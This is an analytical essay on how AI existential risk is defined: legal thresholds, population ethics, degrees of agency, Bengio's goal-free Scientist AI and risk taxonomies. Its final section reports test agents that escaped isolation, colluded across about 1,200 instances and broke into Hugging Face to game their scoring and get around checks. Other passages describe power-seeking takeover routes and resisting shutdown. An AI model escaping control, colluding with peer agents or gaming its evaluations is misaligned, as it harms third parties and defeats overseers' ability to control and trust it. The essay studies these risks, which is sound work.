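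Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with forecasting tournaments, where participants gave a 0.01–0.35% probability of a catastrophe by 2030, with the threshold set at 800 million deaths. The studies also differed in who took part. Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. LEAP is better evidence of the threshold's effect, because the same panel answered both questions. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the probabilities of the 18 risks as if they were independent to show that some catastrophe is nearly certain, since a single disaster could belong to several categories.

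### Where the law draws the line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses a far lower threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

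- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user. An incident also qualifies if the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

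New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same thresholds as California's law. The original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amending bill, which the New York State Assembly (2026) received in January, replaced that definition with California's. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also had a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

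Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its definition is "virtually identical" to those in the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though no one in Congress has formally introduced it.

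LEAP's 62% is not the chance of a catastrophe as California's SB 53 defines it, even though both definitions mention about 50 people. California's monetary threshold is a hundred times lower, and serious injuries count as well as deaths, but the law covers far fewer causes. If an AI system made an error that shut down a power grid and 60 people died, LEAP's forecasters would probably count it. SB 53 would count it only if the model had also done one of the three things the law lists. The law also exempts lawful federal government activity, so it would not count 60 deaths caused by a military AI system in such an operation, although military systems were among the causes LEAP's forecasters named most often.

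Dividing each financial threshold by the matching number of people shows how differently these definitions trade money against lives.

| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's smaller disaster | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | $20 million |
| MIT's catastrophic level | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |
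| LEAP's global catastrophe | Over 10% of people, or about 800 million deaths | None | None |

Probably nobody chose these rates deliberately, but they affect the answers. At LEAP's rate of $2 billion per death, an event will usually qualify as the smaller disaster because of the number of people it kills, while at MIT's rate of $100,000 per death, an event can easily reach the top level through financial losses alone.

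A low threshold makes sense in a law because lawmakers want companies to prepare for disasters well before anything threatens humanity's survival. But the legal definition leaves out some outcomes that are among the worst under other definitions. If people gave up control to AI systems gradually and legally, as they might on the way to the machine-run world of 2070, no single incident would kill anyone or destroy any property. That loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if it never met California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

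### The case for counting present harms

Such a threshold also leaves out harm that falls on people one at a time. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or deception of consumers, and the RAISE Act is unusual in targeting catastrophes. A hiring system that unfairly rejects a million applicants from a minority may do more total harm than an incident that injures 51 people, but only the incident could meet California's threshold.

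Even MIT's scale, which includes discrimination, depends on how widely the harm spreads. "Apartheid-like conditions" count only as severe, while systemic oppression becomes catastrophic when it is global. A country's minority could thus lose nearly everything without the harm reaching the top level for discrimination, even though it makes little difference to them how many people in other countries suffer the same thing.

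One reason to count present harms is that they are certain. Saeri and colleagues note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people every day, whereas any figure for extinction is a guess about something that has never happened. Another reason is that some present harms could grow into catastrophes. Concentration of power is the clearest example, because AI already brings wealth and influence to the companies that own it. Workers and voters have some power over employers and governments, which have always needed their work and cooperation. If AI can replace that work, they will have less power.

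In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should no longer be defined by catastrophes. Under their Safety Conception, research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, whatever their size. They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, under which the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. They say many researchers would agree with the first definition if asked, but often talk and act as if the second were true.

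They judge the two definitions by whether each explains what existing research has in common and whether it would help reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that much of the field's central work is about present systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. Researchers who study how to make models resist manipulation can use the same methods whether the danger is an insult or a bioweapon. Different harms often share a cause as well. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both.

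On the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine two research communities. One chooses projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent. The other does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, so it automatically gives less priority to some useful projects and ignores some useful experts. They think the first community would prevent more harm overall. They add that the catastrophic definition makes it easier for companies to talk about safety while resisting regulation of the products they already sell.

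An obvious worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it really prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not. This reply assumes that researchers can compare the two kinds of work fairly. But as Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say, it is much easier to carry out and assess technical work on systems that already exist. A community that rewards measurable results might therefore drift toward present harms even if catastrophes mattered more. (Whether talk of extinction draws the public's attention away from present harms is a separate question, which researchers have tested with surveys.)

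Their argument is about the scope of a research field, so it doesn't make discrimination an existential risk. Someone can agree that research on biased hiring systems belongs to AI safety and still use "existential" only for extinction. A probability of harm becomes less informative as the definition of harm broadens. If a single discriminatory decision counts, the chance of harm from AI is already 100%, and the useful question is how much harm there will be.

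Most of these definitions also count only harm to humans. None of the ten kinds of harm on MIT's scale directly covers animals or AI systems. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the risk to AI systems' welfare by adapting the column on human rights, which the experts found difficult. The risk received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts and caution against concluding that experts think the risk is unimportant. Anyone who believes that AI systems can suffer could consider their suffering a catastrophe even if every human were doing well.

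### People who do not exist yet

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how important extinction is, because they differ on whose harm counts. Suppose two people both see a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next few decades, and a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors recover completely.

If only the eight billion people alive now count, the two risks are equally bad, because each has an expected toll of 80 million deaths. But extinction also prevents every later generation from being born. If 100 billion more people would otherwise have lived, and their lives count as much as anyone's, extinction means the loss of 108 billion lives. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of 1.08 billion lives, more than 13 times the expected loss from the other disaster.

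Some views fall in between. Someone who gives each future life 1% of the weight of a present one gets an expected loss of 90 million for extinction, only slightly more than for the smaller disaster. The result also depends on the estimate of 100 billion future lives, which would be much lower for someone who expects some other disaster to end humanity within a century anyway.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, since the first war already causes nearly all the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second destroys all of humanity's future.

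The opposing view is that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People who are never born do not miss their lives, so on this view extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist. This fits the common belief that couples do nothing wrong by having no children, even if the children would have been happy. People who hold this view can still care a great deal about future generations. They may want to leave the climate in good condition for anyone born later and still think that nobody is wronged if no more people are born.

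Parfit also described the best-known difficulty for this view. Large decisions affect which people are later born. If a society uses up its resources and leaves its descendants poor, those descendants would never have existed under a more careful policy. As long as their lives are worth living, the waste was not worse for any of them, yet most people think it was wrong. Counting future lives equally also creates a difficulty, because the future could contain so many people that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh enormous benefits to people suffering now.

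Someone who counts only people alive today can still take extinction from AI seriously. If the chance in the next few decades is 10%, the expected toll is 800 million people alive today, which would put it among the world's most urgent problems whether or not future generations count. Counting future generations makes a difference when the probability is small or the date is distant. An extinction in 2200 would kill almost nobody alive now, so someone who counts only present people would give it almost no weight.

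They can also lead to opposite policies. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, but would also delay medical advances that would save 10 million lives a year. Among people alive now, the delay saves 80 million expected lives but loses up to 100 million, so it is not worthwhile. Counting 100 billion future people as well raises the expected lives saved to 1.08 billion, which makes the delay clearly worthwhile.

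## What makes an AI system an agent

People who agree on which harms are existential can still disagree about whether AI could cause them, because they imagine different kinds of AI. One person imagines software that waits for instructions, and another imagines a system that pursues a goal for weeks and finds a way around each obstacle. Only the second sounds like an agent, but the word has at least four meanings in this debate, and a system can fit one of them without fitting the others.

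### Four senses of agency

The least demanding sense of agency concerns prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the best way to predict a thing's behavior is often to treat it as if it had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance. Few people could work out a chess program's next move from its code, but anyone who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Treating a thermostat as if it wanted the room to be at 20°C also works, but a description of its switch would predict its behavior just as well. Dennett thought that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, call his analysis one of the most popular accounts of when to attribute agency.

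A stricter sense requires a goal inside the system, meaning an internal state that represents an outcome and guides the choice of actions. The difference matters in new situations. Suppose a warehouse robot has always delivered parcels to a loading dock with a green door. An observer can predict its behavior equally well by assuming that its goal is the dock or the green door. If someone then paints a different door green, where the robot goes depends on what it learned. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe this problem as goal misgeneralization, in which an AI behaves as intended during training and testing but has learned a different goal that causes unintended behavior once it is in use.

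Agency can also mean autonomy from supervision, or how much a system does without anyone directing or checking it. Chan and colleagues argue that this autonomy is not enough for agency. They point out that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

Finally, agency can mean conscious intention, where a system experiences a desire and acts on it. Risk arguments do not require agency in this sense. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note that many philosophers tie human action to mental states such as beliefs and desires, but they do not require an AI agent to have anything like a human mind. A robot can find its way around a room and do complex work there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

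The other three senses matter more in some arguments than in others. A takeover by a misaligned AI requires behavior that stays directed at a goal as circumstances change, and enough autonomy for the system to get far before anyone intervenes. An internal goal would help explain why the behavior persists. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines the goal-directedness that the argument needs as pursuing goals consistently over long periods, which leaves out experience. A gradual loss of control requires less, because people who delegate enough decisions and stop checking them could lose control to systems that have no lasting goal.

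Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes a power-seeking AI from an ordinary accident by its goal-directedness. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a power-seeking AI would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to stop it. "Trying" here can mean that when people block one route to the goal, the system finds another. Whether the system feels anything makes no difference to the people it defeats, although it may matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether AI successors would be worth having.

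### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can achieve a goal without being told how.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
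- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

They illustrate this with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to enter the queries, pick the relevant papers, read them and write the summary. A more agentic system could do all of this if given only the topic.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy ranges from acting only as someone dictates to acting without oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or reachable only through people. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to setting new goals without limit. Generality ranges from performing no tasks to performing every cognitive task that humans perform.

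The table applies both schemes to four cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored ChatGPT-3.5 themselves, and the other scores and ratings are illustrative.

| | Thermostat | Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | Coding agent of 2026 | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Directness of impact | High | Low | Medium to high | High |
| Goal-directedness | High | Medium | High | High |
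| Long-term planning | None | Low | Medium | High |
| Autonomy (0–5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Efficacy (0–5) | 3 | 2 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Goal complexity (0–5) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Generality (0–5) | 1 | 3 | 3–4 | 5 |

The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on efficacy because even a small direct effect on the physical world scores 3. That is no reason to fear it, since it has one simple goal and can do nothing else. Adding up the scores would therefore be misleading, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present them as a profile instead. They also say that their efficacy scale offers only initial guidance. The scale has no obvious place for a coding agent that can change a live website without a human intermediary, because the website is neither simulated nor physical. A coding agent's efficacy is 3 if a person reviews every change before it takes effect, but arguably 4 if the agent can change important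 systems directly.

A system's agency depends partly on what people connect it to, since the same language model can be used in a chatbot or an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) observes that chatbots often cause harm through users who act on their output, for example by running malicious code, whereas an agent can hack a website itself.

The company scores highest because it can hire people for almost any task and pursue a strategy for decades. It is also a familiar example of agency that doesn't depend on one conscious mind, although its employees are conscious and can refuse to carry out its plans.

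People who agree on every system's scores can still disagree about whether AI agents exist, because they set different minimum scores for agency. If an agent must score at least 2 on all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, ChatGPT-3.5 qualifies. If the minimum is 3, ChatGPT-3.5 doesn't qualify, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools does, since they gave it 4 for goal complexity and 3 for everything else. A Waymo self-driving car also falls short of 3 because it scores 2 for generality, even though it scores 4 on the other dimensions and carries passengers through traffic without a driver. If the minimum is 4, only the company clearly qualifies.

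### What long autonomous tasks have changed

Some doubts about AI agency rest on limits that systems have since overcome. In 2023, Chan and colleagues cited recent findings that large language models planned and reasoned poorly. In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote that limited memory severely restricted the ability of many such models to pursue long-term goals.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave frontier AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to investigate the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. Language models can now do more than produce text for people to act on, and they can keep track of a task over many steps without someone specifying each one. A coding agent that works for days without help has considerable autonomy from supervision, and the easiest way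 to predict what it will do next is to ask what would advance its task.

The agents also showed weaknesses. They made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, dealt unimaginatively with flaws in the research design, failed to back out of dead ends, kept poor track of their resources and drifted from their instructions. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. Two projects are too few to show what such agents can't do, but the results do not support the idea that a system able to work for six days must also have good judgment.

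A skeptic can take the agents' drift from their instructions as evidence that they don't hold a goal firmly enough to carry out a long plan against human opposition. Someone worried about control can answer that a drifting agent is doing things nobody asked for. Neither reading shows that the agents had lasting goals of their own, since people had set their tasks. But the experiment does weaken one safeguard. Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons among the ways to keep an AI from forming complex and dangerous plans, and companies are now selling systems valued for working longer.

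### The tool view and the pressure to build agents

In 2017, the researchers Johnson and Verdicchio expressed the tool view when they wrote that the behavior of computational artifacts is "in the control of the humans that design them", a line Chan and colleagues quote. Neuroscience News reports a related conclusion from Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, that society shapes how far AI can go. He also complained that computer scientists are so focused on the mechanisms that they often judge the social implications badly.

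Defenders of the tool view have good reason to distrust the word "agent", because it can obscure the role of the people who chose a system's objective, labeled its training data and decided to release it. Chan and colleagues share this concern and insist that calling a system agentic does not reduce its makers' responsibility. They still reject the claim that developers fully control what they build. In machine learning, developers choose an objective and a training method but do not write out the resulting behavior. AlphaGo's designers never specified the famously confusing 37th move in its victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The program was still doing what they had trained it to do, so the move was not a bug. Someone can therefore accept the tool view as a principle about who is responsible but reject it as a description of how the technology works.

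Even if AI systems were only tools, economic pressure might turn them into agents. Suppose an AI completes each step of a job in one minute, and a person then takes ten minutes to check it and give the next instruction, for a total of 11 minutes per step. Making the AI ten times faster reduces the total only to 10.1 minutes, while removing the person reduces it to one. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and a company gains more by removing them.

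Chan and colleagues add that an agent may find better solutions than its operators would have thought to specify, and that armies may fear rivals whose weapons don't wait for human decisions. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems. Salesforce's plans fit this argument. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the software company aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025.

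One objection is that unreliable agents cost money, which should slow their adoption. Chan and colleagues accept that failures are a barrier but think investment and hype outweigh it. A more basic limit of the argument is that market pressure explains why systems will do longer tasks with less supervision, but not why they would acquire goals nobody wanted. Businesses want agents that finish the job, and have no use for one that resists being switched off. Unwanted goals require a separate argument about training, and LawZero, a non-profit organization that Bengio helps lead, offers one in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Companies train their models to please users, so the training rewards answers for the effects they have. LawZero thinks this produces flattery and, more generally, "implicit agency", with goals that nobody intended.

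### Bengio's proposal for powerful AI without goals

Bengio and colleagues think that AI could be highly intelligent without being an agent. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Someone who is completely paralyzed may be brilliant but has almost no affordances. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another. A chess program has it because it favors winning over losing. A program that sorts photographs as accurately as it can has no such preference, but it would gain one if its makers arbitrarily gave one category double weight.

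In their view, an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances to pose a serious danger of escaping human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most such risks. Their proposed "Scientist AI" is intelligent but has no goals and very few affordances. Its first component generates theories that explain the available data. Its second takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that are simpler and fit the data better.

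Each question has one correct probability given the theories, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effect it would have. It also treats human statements as evidence to explain. If many people write that AI will never surpass humans, the system must infer why they wrote it instead of learning to repeat it. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, operators can ask the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist.

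The Scientist AI could check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and an action is certain to cause harm according to one and harmless according to the other. An overconfident system might pick the second theory and approve the action. The Scientist AI would report a 50% chance of harm, and a safeguard with any reasonable threshold would block the action.

The main difficulty with an AI that only answers questions is that people could easily turn it into an agent. A user could ask what to do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. If software automated this loop, the combined system would pursue a goal even though the part that answers questions has none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards. They also acknowledge that someone could use the AI to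 design a bioweapon without turning it into an agent.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. According to the argument, serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, but the training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. The argument does not cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor.

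The plan now includes those larger agents. Introducing an interview with Bengio, the podcast host Robert Wiblin says the biggest practical objection to the original proposal is that "the world wants agents". Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. A predictor that only answers questions shows that intelligence doesn't require goals, but anyone who builds an agent from it needs a separate argument that the goals people give it are safe.

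### The charge of anthropomorphism

Critics say that people often attribute human traits to machines when they talk about AI agents. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, found this throughout the 81 peer-reviewed papers they examined. In one, Beltramini defines an intelligent machine as a sentient one with general intelligence. Harvey expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Saavedra-Rivano divides the future into the periods before and after AI becomes self-conscious and reasons from its own view of the world. Bareis and colleagues say such writers tend to assume that AI will become conscious as its performance improves, without showing how more of the same computation could produce consciousness.

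They also object to the way researchers compare people and machines as rivals, starting with the Turing test and continuing through games such as chess and Go. They think a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam implies that passing it would mean defeating humanity. They argue that the literature treats AI as a stand-alone "autonomous" agent whose abilities simply keep growing, with hardly any mention of the investment, chips, data centers and politics that AI depends on.

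Many researchers who take the risk seriously agree that consciousness is the wrong thing to look for. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that words such as "ambition" and "resentment" can obscure the causes of harm by making danger seem to depend on human-like hostility. A system that chooses actions by how well they serve an objective may benefit from gaining resources or staying switched on, whatever the objective is and whether or not the system is conscious. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise say that an AI can seek power without lusting for it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that power-seeking depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power.

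This reply works for arguments that rely on predictable goal-directed behavior, internal goals or autonomy, but not for Harvey's claim about mortality, which depends on a mind. Some of the papers in the review make claims that don't depend on one. Bareis and colleagues, for example, quote Dung, who describes dangerous systems as superior to humans in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking, none of which requires feelings.

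Bengio and colleagues suggest that readers make sense of deceptive AI by putting themselves "in the shoes of the AI" and asking what would be rational given its goals. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and it is legitimate as long as the predictions succeed. But readers may, without noticing, also attribute to the AI a human fear of death and a stable sense of self, and then predict behavior that the system's training gives no reason to expect.

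The reply also leaves the objection about chips and data centers unanswered, since an optimizer needs electricity whether or not it is conscious. Bengio and colleagues address part of this objection by suggesting that an AI that still depended on human labor could pay people to work for it, influence leaders covertly or hack infrastructure. Whether anyone would notice and cut off its computing power depends on institutions as much as on the AI itself.

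### Power instead of general intelligence

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, proposes judging an AI's danger partly by its "power-intelligence", its capacity to exert influence across a range of similar environments that contain other agents. On this definition, an AI is dangerous if it has a lot of this capacity and its relations with other agents might give it an incentive to harm them. Forecasts often treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence as the start of the danger, but the article argues that this is the wrong property to watch because it leaves out how an AI's abilities and strategies depend on the other agents around it.

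One AI system might pass every written exam but bargain badly, while another knows little outside finance but excels at persuasion and forming alliances. The first could have more general intelligence but less power-intelligence than the second. Someone who worries only once AI matches people at most tasks might overlook the second system.

The article examines relations such as competition and dependence, which can change while the AI stays the same. Suppose an AI relies on human workers to run the power plants that supply it. Harming the workers would harm its own prospects. If robots replace them, that reason for restraint disappears. Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison with predators, which would starve if they hunted their prey to extinction.

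General intelligence still matters, since a system that can learn almost anything can also learn to persuade and negotiate. The new definition also still requires agency, because an incentive to harm others can only influence a system that in some sense pursues goals. A pure question-answering AI would not be dangerous in this way, however much it knew, though a person using it could be.

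## Whether the harm is done by AI, by people or by institutions

If a terrorist starts a pandemic with help from a chatbot that only answered questions, some people would call this an AI risk because AI made the attack easier. Others reserve the term for harm that an AI system does on its own, and would classify the pandemic as terrorism. A person's estimate of AI risk therefore depends on which causes they count, as well as which outcomes.

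### Misuse, accidents and structure

By 2019, people who wrote about AI risk usually divided it into misuse, meaning unethical and especially malicious use, and accidents. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories describe only the last step before the harm, either a person's bad act or a system's malfunction. They added structural risk, where AI changes people's circumstances in ways that push even careful, well-meaning people toward dangerous choices.

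"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" uses the outbreak of the First World War as a historical example. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's railroads contributed to the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. AI might similarly make nuclear war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. A country that can strike back after a nuclear attack has little reason to fire first. But if AI helped a rival locate that country's hidden submarines and missiles, the country might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing them.

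Structural pressures can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

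One useful way to classify a harm is by whose behavior would have to change to prevent it. For misuse, that person is malicious, and for an accident, it is often a careless engineer. A risk is structural if changing any one person's behavior would barely reduce it, because everyone else would still face the same pressures.

The test doesn't settle every case. A company that releases a system it knows to be unreliable may not want to hurt anyone, so "misuse" seems wrong, but "accident" makes the company sound less responsible than it is.

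### Sorting by cause, accountability and intent

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside name four sources of risk:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm.
- An AI race is competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or give up control to them, even though this is in nobody's interest.
- Organizational risks are accidents that arise from complex systems and the organizations that run them, as at Chernobyl.
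- Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control because the systems are far more intelligent than they are.

This list splits the old category of accidents in two. A dangerous model that leaks because of lax security is an organizational failure, while a model that pursues the wrong goal is a rogue AI. But several sources can contribute to one disaster. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone malicious obtains it. If that person causes a pandemic, the attacker, the company and the race have all contributed.

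Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort society-wide harms by accountability instead. They ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI, which lead to six types:

1. No unified group is accountable for creating the AI.
2. The creators did not expect it to have a major impact on society.
3. They expected a major impact but no substantial risk.
4. They anticipated harm as a side effect and went ahead anyway.
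5. They intended harm and were not acting for a state.
6. They intended harm and were acting for a state.

None of the six types is reserved for harm the AI itself chooses to do. If a system deceives its users or resists being switched off, Critch and Russell classify this as Type 3, provided its makers meant well.

Type 1 covers harm that nobody in particular caused. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell imagine a version that people can't reverse, although nobody plans it and no single AI system rebels. Companies automate their management because those that keep human managers can't compete. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then supply one another with everything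 they need. Since they no longer have to please people to stay in business, they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then people depend on them too heavily to stop them.

A third approach classifies each risk separately. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published frameworks and records whether a human or an AI causes each one, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. It defines intentional harm as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so an AI can also cause intentional harm.

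The March 2026 version of the repository attributes 42% of its 1,480 coded risks to AI and 38% to humans. The other 21% arise from interaction between the two or have no clear source (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). These are shares of database entries, so a trivial risk counts as much as a catastrophic one. They reflect what researchers have written about, not who is more likely to cause a disaster. The repository's categories of harm also overlap, as Saeri and colleagues found when they used them in their expert survey. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities".

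### Three cases under four schemes

The table applies each scheme's definitions to three cases. In the first, terrorists use a company's chatbot to plan an engineered pandemic. In the second, two governments race to deploy AI weapons, each removes human checks to keep up with the other, and a malfunction starts a war. In the third, a company's AI system seizes money and computing power to help it pursue its goal.

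| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Critch and Russell | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic planned with AI help | Misuse | Malicious use | Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the chatbot's makers expected; Type 5 if the terrorists built the AI | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Arms race that removes safeguards | Structural | AI race | Type 6 if one government is accountable; Type 1 if nobody is | Human or other, unintentional, before and after deployment |
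| AI that seizes resources | Accident | Rogue AI | Type 3, or Type 4 if its makers foresaw the danger | AI, intentional, after deployment |

The AI's seizure of resources is an accident if judged by what its makers wanted, but intentional if judged by what the system was pursuing. Asking who created the AI also changes how the pandemic is classified. If the company knew that its chatbot could help terrorists and released it anyway, answering Critch and Russell's questions traces the pandemic to the company's indifference, even though the terrorists did the killing.

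If only autonomous AI action counts, the pandemic doesn't count, because people planned and carried it out. The arms race is harder to classify. The weapon that malfunctions acts on its own, but people chose to remove the checks that might have stopped it. Only the seizure of resources clearly counts. This rule would exclude 58% of the coded risks in the repository.

The rule can change a forecast just as much. Suppose someone gives a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe through the pandemic, 2% through the arms race and 5% through an AI that seizes resources, and assumes that no two of these happen together. Their total is 10%. It falls to 7% if they leave out the pandemic, and to 5% if they also blame the arms race on people. Someone who holds the tool view might blame people for all three, and could then say that AI itself poses no existential risk while accepting a 10% chance of an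 existential catastrophe that involves AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the agents. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they expected it to help the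 group cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They also put great effort into getting around a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

Hugging Face reached a different conclusion about the motive. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it thought the agents were seeking the test's answers. On both accounts, the agents were trying to score well without doing the work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this proxy gaming, which means pursuing a measure of success instead of success itself. People also do this, as when French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for each rat's tail in 1902 and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go.

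California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. OpenAI also allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although according to Xinhua's report on the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

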